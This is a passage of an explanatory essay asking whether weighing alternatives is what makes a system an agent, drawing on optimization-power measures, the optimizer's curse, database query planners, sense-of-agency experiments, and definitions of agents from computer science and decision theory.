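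The measure grows slowly with the number of random options. On average, a share of 1/(*n* + 1) of all possible values is at least as high as the best of *n*, which corresponds to log₂(*n* + 1) bits. Ten options give 3.5 bits, a hundred give 6.7 and a million give about 20. Each doubling of the number of options adds roughly one bit. (Calculating the bits for each run and then averaging them gives slightly higher figures that grow at nearly the same rate.) A program that takes a single random option also scores one bit, since half of all values are at least as high on average, so a program can get a positive score without comparing options.

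A high score isn't a sign that a system compared many alternatives either. Yudkowsky points out that someone randomly rearranging a book's letters would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A playwright doesn't work this way. Similarly, if a robot can press one of two buttons, and one of them produces the best of a million possible meals, the robot scores about 20 bits by pressing that button, even though it weighed at most two options.

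One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. A later reader suggested separating power, which one can observe from outside, from effort, which depends on how the search works. The threshold claim is about something closer to effort, but one still has to decide whose effort counts. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to do their work only once, whereas the program had to optimise every game separately.

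The measure is harder to apply to a control process because, as *Selection vs Control* points out, there is no obvious baseline for what would have happened without optimization. A missile that hits a moving target might score many bits compared with one that turns at random, but fewer compared with one that flies straight to where the target was at launch.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the program's scores have been exact. Real scores contain errors, and a program that takes the highest score tends to pick options whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an option chosen this way will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average when taken alone.

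Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) proves that the error in the chosen option's score averages zero or more. The program chooses the option with the highest score, so that option scores at least as high as the truly best option. Its true value is at most that of the truly best option. The error in its score is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best option's score, and that second error averages zero.

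Smith and Winkler's main example assumes that all options are equally good and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. With two options, the higher score is too high by 0.56 on average. The table compares this overestimate with the gain from choosing among random options without error.

| Options evaluated | Average value of the best (values from 0 to 1, no errors) | Optimization power of that average | Average overrating of the winner (equal options, noisy scores) |
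|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.6 bits | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.0 bits | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.5 bits | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.7 bits | 2.51 |

Overrating is greatest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ is 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average, and the program picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When Δ is 3, the average overrating falls to 0.07, and the program picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The original paper gave the overrating for Δ = 1 as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

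Shared errors also reduce the problem. Suppose two options are equally good and each score is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the program usually overrates the winner. If both scores are always wrong in the same direction, the winner's score is too high only half the time and right on average. A route planner whose records overstate the speed on every road by the same amount would predict the wrong arrival times, but comparing more roads would not increase the error.

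Overrating does not always lead to a bad choice. If all the options are equally good, it makes no difference which one the program takes. More typically, the options' true values also vary, say with a standard deviation of one, the same as the errors. The best-scoring of ten options then has an average score of 2.18, of which 1.09 is true value and the rest is error. With a hundred options, the average score is 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value. Half of the increase in score is error, but the program still does better with more options.

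More options can make the choice worse if some scores are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction. The highest label is 60, so someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

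The reader made each wrong label by adding the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. With one unreliable box beside the reliable one, the unreliable box's label is above 50 about 26 per cent of the time. With nine, at least one of their labels is above 50 about 94 per cent of the time. Adding unreliable boxes therefore makes the person much more likely to choose badly. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* makes a similar point about charities, where one programme can look better than another because its estimated effect is more uncertain.

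The remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend is to combine each score with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the person knows that boxes of this kind contain about 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The labels' errors have a standard deviation of about 8.2. If we treat both as normally distributed, the best estimate for the box marked 60 is

45 + (60 − 45) × 5² / (5² + 8.2²) ≈ 49

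This is below 50, so the person should take the reliable box. Ben-Haim asks where such prior knowledge would come from, and without it the correction is no better than a guess. So a system also needs to know more about its own errors to benefit from considering more alternatives.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

A different argument for having many options comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described how the number of responses available to a regulator limits what it can achieve. He called this the law of requisite variety.

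Suppose a conveyor belt delivers parcels that are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 centimetres to the right of where they should be. A robot arm can either leave a parcel alone or move it 4 centimetres to the left. If the arm moves only the parcels that are at least 4 centimetres out, every parcel ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres to the right, so the eight possible disturbances lead to only four outcomes.

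No other way of using the two responses leaves fewer than four. Whatever the rule, the arm has to use the same response for at least four of the eight disturbances. Since the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, those four disturbances produce four outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To put every parcel in exactly the right place, the arm would need eight responses.

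The law holds only if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. If a fixed rail ran along the left side of the belt, the arm could push every parcel against it. All eight parcels would end up in the same position, and one response would be enough.

Ashby's law is a good reason to build regulators with many available responses, but it gives no reason to think that they have to represent or evaluate those responses. The arm can follow the rule "if the parcel is at least 4 centimetres out, move it 4 centimetres" without scoring either response. An arm with eight responses could place every parcel perfectly by looking up the right movement in a list of eight. Comparing responses also cannot make up for missing ones. If the arm's program simulated a thousand different movements but its motor could perform only two, the parcels would still end up in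 at least four positions.

### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Simon used the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The house seller and the route planner that takes the first acceptable road both satisfice.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. If options again have random values between 0 and 1, a program that accepts the first one above 0.8 examines five on average, because one option in five is good enough. The option it accepts has an average value of 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1. A program that always takes the best of a fixed number of options would have to examine nine to do as well.

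Whether this program weighs alternatives depends partly on luck. One time in five, the first option is good enough and the program stops. The rest of the time, it scores at least two options and rejects all but the last. If a system were an agent only while it was scoring two or more options, this program would be an agent four times in five, depending on the order in which the options came up. This is hard to believe, since the program follows the same procedure every time. Someone who requires only the *ability* to compare can avoid this result by counting the program as an agent every time.

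It is also unclear whether the later occasions count, because the program never compares two options with each other and forgets each rejected option before looking at the next. It would have taken an earlier option if that option had scored higher, so one could say that it acts on the comparison, but one could equally describe it as making a series of separate yes-or-no decisions.

The standard can also introduce a comparison. Simon suggested in 1955 that a person's standard may rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A seller who has turned down several offers just below her asking price may lower it, so her decision about the next offer depends on the earlier ones. She is comparing offers indirectly, even if she never considers two at once. A program with a fixed standard of 0.8 makes no such comparison, although whoever chose 0.8 may have done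 so by comparing options.

### Fewer positions, better moves

A chess program can win while examining far fewer positions than its opponent. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match between their program AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

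If both programs had been picking from random candidates, a thousandfold difference would have given AlphaZero about ten fewer bits of optimization power. But AlphaZero had a neural network, trained by playing against itself, that estimated which moves were worth examining and who was likely to win from a position. Its evaluations took much longer than those of Stockfish, which at the time relied on scoring rules written by people, but they were more informative. AlphaZero could therefore focus on a few promising lines.

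The programs ran on different hardware, so the match is not a clean test of the two kinds of search. It also did not show that speed is unimportant. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced much of its handwritten scoring with a small neural network that was fast enough to keep the search very large, and the program became considerably stronger.

Also, a program's options in the sense used for the route planner are its legal moves, not the positions it searches. A player typically has a few dozen legal moves in a position, and both programs had to choose among the same ones. Most of the other positions they searched were used to work out how good those moves were. Searching a thousand times as many positions can improve the estimate for each move without adding any moves to choose from.

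Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests limiting the curse by having a planner spend most of its remaining effort checking the option that looks best, since that option's high score may be an error. The reader's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search. It repeatedly returns to promising moves, so a move that looked good by accident tends to lose its lead. Here extra computation helps because the program evaluates the same options more carefully.

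### Do people feel more like agents with more options?

Psychologists have studied how the number of options affects people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) asked students to press a button while watching a clock whose hand went round every 2.5 seconds. Depending on the block of trials, the students had to press one particular button or could choose among three or seven. A tone sounded 0.2 seconds after each press, and the students reported where the hand had been when they pressed the button or when they heard the tone.

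The experiment relied on an effect called intentional binding. When people cause a tone by a voluntary action, they tend to perceive the action slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than when each happens alone. Many psychologists use the size of this shift as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In the data from 23 students, the two shifts added up to about 12 milliseconds with one button, 30 with three and 67 with seven.

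Only the difference between one button and seven was statistically significant, and that was on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in a single direction. The pattern also depends heavily on the control trials, which had no tone. When a tone followed, the students placed their button presses 11 to 13 milliseconds too early on average, however many buttons they could choose from. Without a tone, they placed the press 58 milliseconds too early with seven buttons, 36 with one and 19 with three, which is why the shift in the timing of the press was largest with seven.

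More importantly for the threshold claim, every button produced the same tone. Barlas and Obhi note that the students had no obvious reason to prefer one button to another. The students had up to seven actions but nothing to weigh, so the experiment shows at most that people respond to having more buttons.

Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, also asked people directly how much control they felt. Their 22 participants pressed one of up to four arrow keys, and an arrow then appeared on the screen, pointing in the direction of the key half the time. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating of control was 3.32 with one permitted key, 3.50 with two, 3.70 with three and 3.87 with four. Each extra key raised the rating by about the same amount, including the second, which first gave participants a choice.

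Whether the arrow matched the key affected ratings almost three times as much as whether there was one key or four. Participants gave an average rating of 4.40 when it matched and 2.80 when it didn't. The match was random, so they felt more control after a lucky result.

In a 2017 study that Adlam and colleagues cite, Kulakova and colleagues gave participants a task with risky choices. The researchers varied separately whether participants could compare their action with an alternative and whether they could compare the outcomes. Participants' sense of agency was strongest when they could make both comparisons, even when they learned about the alternatives only after acting. They could not have used that information to choose, so at least part of the feeling must come from looking back at the action.

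A more recent experiment tests something closer to weighing, because the number of options stays the same. In *Rational choices elicit stronger sense of agency in brain and behavior* (Yavuz, Bonicalzi and colleagues, 2025), 53 people chose repeatedly between two coloured balls. Each colour was worth between one and four points, but any ball had a 50 per cent chance of paying out. Participants reported more control when the two balls had different values than when they were identical. This fits the idea that people associate control with having a reason for their choice. But they also reported more control when a sensible choice paid out, even though the payout was a matter of chance.

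Feelings like these are weak evidence about what agency is. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes feeling in control of an action or event from actually controlling it, and describes cases where one occurs without the other. People with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the front of the brain, reach for nearby objects but experience the movements as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that they control events they have no influence on. *Persistence of Internal Representations of Alternative Voluntary Actions* suggests that in healthy people, options they did not choose remain active in the mind, and that this may be enough to make them feel free even when their surroundings limit what they can do.

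Intentional binding doesn't require a choice between actions. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the original 2002 study found the effect when participants had only one key and decided only when to press it. A defender of the threshold claim could answer that they still had alternatives, since they could have pressed the key a second earlier or later. But by that reasoning, participants in the one-button condition of Barlas and Obhi's experiment also had many alternatives, so the experiment did not compare people who had a choice with people who had none.

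## Are programs that compare thousands of alternatives agents?

If comparing alternatives is sufficient for agency, then every program that compares options and acts on the result is an agent. Karnofsky's counterexample is Google Maps, but its user has to act on the result, so a program whose choice is also carried out is a better test. Most large databases contain such a program, the query planner, which may compare thousands of alternatives to answer a single question.

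### How a query planner works

Suppose a company's database has a table of 10 departments, a table of 100 employees and a table of 1,000 shifts. Every employee belongs to one department and to one of five teams of 20, and each team works 200 of the shifts. A manager asks for a list of who worked each shift and which department they belong to. To produce it, the database has to join the tables by matching up the rows that belong together. It joins two tables first and then joins the result with the third.

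The final list has 20,000 rows whichever tables are joined first, but the amount of work depends on the order. *Join Ordering*, lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, works through an example with the same numbers. It estimates the work a plan takes by adding up the rows that each join produces.

| Tables joined first | Rows after the first join | Rows after the second join | Cost |
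|---|---|---|---|
| Departments and employees | 100 | 20,000 | 20,100 |
| Departments and shifts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Employees and shifts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The middle plan produces 10,000 rows because nothing links departments directly to shifts, so the database has to pair every department with every shift.

With more tables, the number of possible plans grows very quickly. If a plan adds one table at a time, in a single chain, ten tables allow 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A branching plan can also join some tables separately and combine the results later. Including these, the number of plans for *n* tables is

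(2*n* − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!

which is 17,643,225,600 for ten tables. Branching plans are sometimes much cheaper. In one of the Munich examples, with four small tables, the best chain costs 24 and the best branching plan costs 6.

Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues described the classic way of choosing a plan in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (1979). They had built a planner for System R, an experimental database at IBM. It predicts the cost of each plan from stored statistics, such as the number of rows in a table, using the formula

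cost = pages fetched from disk + *W* × rows retrieved

where *W* is an adjustable weight for the processor's share of the work. Some of the predictions rest on guesses. If a column has no index, for example, the planner assumes that one row in ten will match any given value. The statistics can also be out of date, because the system refreshes them only when a user runs a command. Even so, Selinger and colleagues reported preliminary results in which the planner picked the truly cheapest plan in a large majority of cases, although its cost predictions were often inaccurate.

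The database then translates the chosen plan into machine code and runs it immediately or stores it. A stored plan may run many times without further comparison, like the robot that evaluates its options overnight and looks up the results the next day.

### How the planner avoids scoring every plan

System R's planner used dynamic programming, the method that let the faster robot program find its best ten moves without scoring every plan. Once a database has joined a particular set of tables, the work of adding the rest does not depend on the order in which it joined the first set. So for each set, the planner needs to store only the way of joining it that takes the least work.

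Suppose a query involves ten tables and the planner joins them in a single chain. It can join the first three, A, B and C, in six orders. It keeps the order that takes the least work and drops the other five. Each of those five could have continued in 7! = 5,040 ways, so the planner has ruled out 25,200 complete plans without scoring any of them. However, a way of joining A, B and C that takes more work may deliver the rows already sorted, which can save work later, so the planner also keeps the partial plan that takes the least work for each useful sort order.

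Ono and Lohman (1990), in *Measuring the Complexity of Join Enumeration in Query Optimization*, worked out how many joins such a planner has to evaluate. If it may join any two tables and consider branching plans, the number for *n* tables is

(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / 2

For ten tables this is 28,501 joins, which stand in for 17.6 billion plans. If the planner considers only chains, it evaluates 5,065.

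The method is still in use, and a database course at the University of Washington taught it in 2025. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, normally runs a near-exhaustive search, according to its *Query Handling as a Complex Optimization Problem*. When a query has so many joins that this would take too long, the database switches to a genetic algorithm, which looks for a reasonable plan and may miss the best one, according to PostgreSQL's *Planner/Optimizer*.

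### What is missing?

The query planner meets Salamon's definition of a could/would/should algorithm, because it estimates the resources each possible plan would use and has the plan with the lowest estimate executed. It also meets the definition offered in reply to her. Because it scores plans by their predicted effects, it even counts as a consequentialist agent, though few people would call it an agent of any kind.

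Comparing more alternatives would not make a query planner an agent. The same program compares three plans for the manager's query and evaluates thousands of joins for a query with ten tables, but it doesn't seem any closer to being an agent in the second case. The number can also depend on how the tables are linked. Ono and Lohman show that a planner that joins only directly linked tables evaluates 165 joins when ten tables are linked in a line, and 2,304 when nine of them link to the tenth. If agency began at 1,000 evaluations, the same software would be an agent for one query and not for the other.

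Continuing interaction may not be enough to make a query planner an agent. The planner produces a plan and stops, whereas a person or an animal keeps responding to what happens. But some databases, including Oracle's, can switch to a different way of joining two tables partway through a query if far more rows arrive than the planner expected. This makes the database better at its job but not much more like an agent. People also hesitate to call a thermostat an agent, though it interacts with a room for years.

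The planner's actions may not be confined to the computer, and even if they were, that might not rule it out as an agent. In 1979, fetching a page from disk usually meant moving a mechanical arm across a spinning platter, so System R's planner was choosing between physical movements. Much the same program could also choose the order in which warehouse robots collect boxes. If the warehouse version is an agent and the database version is not, the difference lies in the equipment attached to the program. And a program that trades shares or plays an online game can seem quite agent-like although everything it does happens on computers.

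Every plan the planner considers returns the same rows, and only the time and effort vary. That alone may not rule out agency, since someone who compares three routes home and takes the quickest would also get home by any of them.

The planner also has no goals of its own. The manager decides what to ask for, and the programmers chose the cost formula. But a lawyer pursuing a client's goals is still an agent, and so is an employee doing an assigned task. One could answer that the lawyer and the employee also have goals of their own and could refuse. Anyone who gives this answer has to explain what makes a goal someone's own. A goal can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere, since evolution and upbringing gave people many of theirs. Keeping a goal for a long time isn't enough to make it one's own, because the planner applies the same cost formula to every query for years.

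Learning does not distinguish agents from other systems either. Many spam filters learn from the messages that users mark as junk, and few people consider them agents. A person who could no longer learn anything new would still act. Database researchers have built planners that learn from the running times of earlier plans. This improves their estimates, but they still answer one query at a time.

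The planner works on a query for a fraction of a second, and little except the statistics carries over to the next one. Lasting longer would not by itself make it an agent, since rocks last much longer. Agency also doesn't seem to require much memory. After brain surgery in 1953, the American Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but he still held conversations and did crossword puzzles.

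No single addition would make the planner clearly an agent, though several together might. Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can monitor its queries, create an index when it predicts that one would help, check whether the queries then run faster, and remove the index if they do not. It acts without waiting for a request, and the changes it makes affect what it measures later. If this system seems more like an agent than the 1979 planner, it is not because it compares more alternatives.

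Someone who thinks comparison is sufficient can accept that the planner is a very limited agent. The intuition that it isn't one may come from its dull task or from the word "database", and such intuitions are weak evidence. But "agent" then means only "program that compares options and acts on the result", so we learn nothing new about the planner by calling it an agent, and we gain no reason to expect it to resemble people in any other way. Adlam and colleagues avoid this problem because they claim only that their three conditions are necessary for agency.

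### Producing a plan and carrying it out

In 2012 Karnofsky used the difference between planning and acting to criticise the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He described two kinds of program that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An "agent" then performs the action, while a "tool" shows the user a summary of the calculation, including the action, its likely effects and other actions that scored well. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility of building advanced AI as a tool, which seemed to him much safer.

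A query planner can work in both ways. If a PostgreSQL user puts EXPLAIN before a query, the database displays the plan it has chosen but does not run it. Without that word, the database makes the same comparison and runs the plan. On Karnofsky's distinction, leaving out that one word turns a tool into an agent, but the database seems no more like an agent when it runs the query than when it displays the plan. Carrying out the result of a comparison may be necessary for agency, but it does not seem to be enough to make the planner an agent.

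The distinction matters more for safety, since a person who sees a plan before it is carried out can reject it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the following month that a powerful general-purpose planner would be very different from Google Maps. A driver knows what she wants from a route and roughly what following it involves. A plan to cure a disease could have countless side effects, and the program would have to work out which ones its users would want to know about. The users might also be unable to tell a good plan from a disastrous one. A database administrator reading the output of EXPLAIN has a smaller version of this problem. She can follow the chosen plan step by step, but she cannot check it against 17.6 billion others and has to trust the cost estimates.

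There is also pressure to remove human approval. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that has to wait for approval will lose out to one that acts by itself. A busy database, for example, answers thousands of queries per second, so nobody could approve the plan for each one.

### Splitting an agent into parts

Recent work on AI safety suggests another way to think about the planner, by dividing agency into four parts: goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means of carrying plans out. Most people have all four, but the parts can also come from different sources. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes, the patient supplies the goal and the doctor supplies everything else. When a client follows a consultant's advice, the consultant may supply only the plan.

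In a database, the manager's query supplies the goal, the stored statistics supply the knowledge, the planner makes the plan, and a separate component called the executor runs it. The planner does only one part of the job, which helps explain why it does not seem to be an agent on its own. This explanation is incomplete, because once the manager has sent the query, the database as a whole has all four parts, and few people would call it an agent either. The manager and the database together could be called an agent, but the manager was already one and would still be one if she went through the shift records by hand.

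If the division is right, even very skilful comparison of alternatives could be done by a component that has no desires. People can plan this way to some extent. A locksmith, for example, can work out how a burglar would get into a house without wanting to rob it. It is less certain that engineers could build a powerful general planner without also giving it goals that distort its plans. The query planner is poor evidence on this point because it plans only how to carry out database commands, and its programmers wrote its criterion in one line.

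### What computer scientists have meant by "agent"

Computer science has its own definitions of an agent, and most do not mention comparing alternatives. We can apply them to the query planner, a thermostat and a spam filter.

Suppose the filter estimates the probability *p* that a message is spam and then either delivers the message or moves it to the junk folder. Its designers consider junking a real message 99 times as bad as delivering spam. The expected loss from junking a message is 99 × (1 − *p*), and the expected loss from delivering it is *p*, so junking has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 0.99. The filter could weigh the two alternatives by calculating both losses each time and choosing the lower, or it could compare one number with a standard by checking whether *p* is above 0.99. Both methods sort messages the same way, so the inbox wouldn't show which one the filter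 used.

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. All three systems qualify if reading a query or a message counts as perceiving. The definition is deliberately broad. Russell and Norvig remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent, though this would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a strict division between agents and non-agents.

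Their ladder, from reflex agents to utility-based ones, therefore ranks systems that already count as agents in this broad sense. The thermostat and the spam filter with the fixed cutoff are at the bottom as simple reflex agents. The spam filter that calculates both costs resembles a utility-based agent. The query planner is also near the top, because it predicts the results of its options and scores them on a scale. It ranks above a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it meets an obstacle. The ladder shows how a system selects actions, and a high position is no evidence that the system is an agent in any stricter sense.

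In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. The query planner lacks initiative, since it does nothing until a query arrives. The thermostat and the spam filter respond to changes, but neither communicates with other agents in the intended sense. The strong notion adds mental concepts such as belief, intention and obligation. Neither notion includes comparing alternatives as a separate condition, though an agent with several goals would often need to do so.

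In their 1996 paper "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?", Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and keeps sensing and changing it to further an agenda of its own, in a way that influences what the system will sense later. They ruled out a payroll program because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. They accepted the thermostat, which heats a room and keeps measuring the room's temperature. The query planner fails for the same reasons as the payroll program. The spam filter is harder to classify. Spammers may reword their messages to get past it, so its decisions can affect what it receives later, but it does not junk messages for that purpose.

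| System | Does it weigh alternatives? | Russell and Norvig's broad definition | Wooldridge and Jennings' weak notion | Franklin and Graesser's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query planner | Yes | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | No | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Spam filter | Depends on its code | Agent | Not an agent | Probably not an agent |

Franklin and Graesser's definition classifies both the planner and the thermostat the opposite way from the threshold claim. It depends on whether a system's actions affect what it later senses. That is a reasonable concern for people who build software that has to keep running in a changing environment, but it doesn't make the definition more authoritative for philosophy than Salamon's.

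### Agents that follow one rule

Social scientists use "agent" more loosely still in agent-based modelling, which simulates many individuals separately to see what they produce together. The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example in 1971. In his model, two groups of households are scattered over a grid with some empty squares. A household stays where it is if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group, and moves if not.

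If the required share is 30 per cent, a household with six neighbours, two of them from its own group, has 33 per cent and stays. If one of those two leaves and nobody replaces it, the household has one of five, or 20 per cent, and moves to an empty square. Its departure may leave another household below 30 per cent, which then moves too, and so on. In a popular computer version of the model, households that want only 30 per cent typically end up with about 70 per cent, so the grid becomes strongly segregated although no household wanted that.

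In the simplest versions, a discontented household moves to an empty square at random. It checks its surroundings against a standard, much as a thermostat does, and never compares two squares. Modellers call it an agent because the simulation tracks it individually, whereas an older kind of model might have used one equation for the whole population. They would also call it an agent if it scored every empty square and moved to the best. The modellers are not making a claim about what agency is, so their usage is not a counterexample to the claim that agency requires comparison. But it does mean that we cannot tell from the word "agents" whether anything in a program weighs alternatives.

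### Has the word lost its use?

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that something like this has happened. She describes two papers from the same AI conference that both have "agent" in their titles. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs trained by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Companies that sell language-model agents also define them in different ways. Bent thinks this makes test results hard to compare, because each benchmark's creators test for their own idea of an agent. She also thinks lawmakers may write rules around obsolete or incomplete definitions.

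Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through planning and execution in several steps, "not just optimization". And it must keep an up-to-date representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three can vary in five qualities: sophisticated interaction with the environment, complex goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent calls the result "agenticness" and leaves the word "agency" to philosophers.

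Bent's requirements exclude the spam filter, since she rules out basic classification systems. They also seem to exclude an ordinary thermostat, which changes the temperature of a room but makes no plans. The query planner is harder to classify. Its statistics persist between queries, and its plans have several steps. Selinger and colleagues say that the planner treats commands to change or delete data much like requests to retrieve data, so the plans it chooses can have lasting effects. The most likely reason to exclude it is that it only optimises, whereas Bent says an agent's goals should adapt to the environment and not be fixed targets.

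However, that requirement is hard to apply. One of her examples of a system that just qualifies is an inventory program that always aims to manage a warehouse efficiently but changes its approach when space runs short or an urgent order arrives. The query planner also always aims for low cost and changes its approach when the tables grow. If a fixed goal with flexible methods is enough for the inventory program, it should be enough for the planner. If it isn't enough, a chess program that only tries to win would not be an agent either.

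Learning causes a similar difficulty. Bent says older expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, fall below the minimum for agency partly because they do not learn. But learning is one of her graded qualities, not one of the three requirements, and she counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent although it cannot improve with experience. The vacuum cleaner qualifies because it cleans the floor, keeps a map and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. It could do all of this by following fixed rules, without comparing routes.

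## Can decision theory or a causal test identify an agent from outside?

Someone watching a robot vacuum cleaner cross a room cannot tell whether it compared routes or followed a fixed rule. Economists cannot observe people's reasoning either, so they often infer preferences from choices. If this worked for machines, an observer could identify agents without looking inside them.

### Reading preferences off choices

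Suppose an engineer can't read the route planner's code but can change the chance of heavy traffic in its records and watch which road the car takes. The car takes the motorway when the chance is below one third, the back road when it is above four fifths, and the ring road in between. At one third, the motorway and the ring road must have the same expected utility:

⅔ × U(20 minutes) + ⅓ × U(60 minutes) = ⅔ × U(30 minutes) + ⅓ × U(40 minutes)

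So the drop in utility from 40 to 60 minutes is twice the drop from 20 to 30. Likewise, the switch at four fifths means that the utility of 38 minutes lies four fifths of the way from that of 30 minutes to that of 40. With enough such observations, the engineer could work out the planner's whole utility function except for its zero point and unit.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not require the chooser to calculate anything. It does seem to exclude some behaviour, because one axiom forbids circular preferences. If a car took the motorway over the ring road, the ring road over the back road, and the back road over the motorway, no set of scores for the three roads would fit its choices.

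### A utility function for a rock

The exclusion disappears if the utility function can depend on anything at all. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct a utility function for any system whose behaviour one knows completely. For a history *h* and an action *a*,

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

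Over 100 moments the system scores 100, and anything that behaved differently would score less. A rock gets a point for every moment it lies still, so it is a perfect maximiser, which is the pebble objection in mathematical form. The car with circular preferences is also a perfect maximiser, because its history includes which roads were on offer. It can get a point for taking the motorway when the alternative is the ring road, and another for taking the back road when the alternative is the motorway.

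Shah describes a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, yet both maximise a utility function. He was replying to the argument that a very intelligent AI system would have to be goal-directed because it would avoid inconsistent choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions an even simpler example, a function that gives zero to everything, which any system's behaviour maximises.

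People with consistent preferences can still use the theorem to decide how to act under uncertainty. The theorem also rules out more behaviour if utility may depend only on the state of the world at a given time. The car with circular preferences then violates the axioms again, because arriving by the motorway must have the same value whichever other road was available.

One reply to the triviality argument is to restrict which utility functions count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this either by penalising complicated functions or by considering only functions of something other than the system's own actions. Penalising complexity does not by itself exclude the rock, because "one point for lying still" is a very simple function. To exclude it, one would also have to require that the function describe the behaviour better than a plain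 description does. The rock's function fails that requirement because "it lies still" is just as short. Excluding functions of the system's own actions rules out the rock's function directly, but someone then has to decide what the function may depend on instead.

Shah suggests a different restriction, to systems that contain an explicit utility function and maximise it. He expects such systems to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside a system has to be fairly simple. This seems right for the route planner, but applying the restriction requires looking inside the system.

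### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. He called this treatment the intentional stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance and the design stance. To predict what an old-fashioned thermostat will do, someone taking the physical stance works out how far its metal strip bends at 18 degrees and whether that closes the circuit. Someone taking the design stance relies on the thermostat's purpose, which is to switch the heating on when the room is colder than the dial setting. Someone taking the intentional stance supposes that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18.

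All three give the right prediction, but the intentional stance adds almost nothing to the design stance here. Dennett was still willing to count thermostats as very simple systems with beliefs. He excluded a lectern, because anyone can predict that it will stay put without supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. The intentional stance is much more useful for a chess program, whose opponent cannot follow its calculations but can expect it to capture an undefended queen.

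One objection is that what helps with prediction depends on who is predicting. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance, but people would still be agents. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or in many other ways that have little in common physically. Someone who knows what the stockbroker wants can see that all of them would lead to the same purchase.

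### Agents and devices

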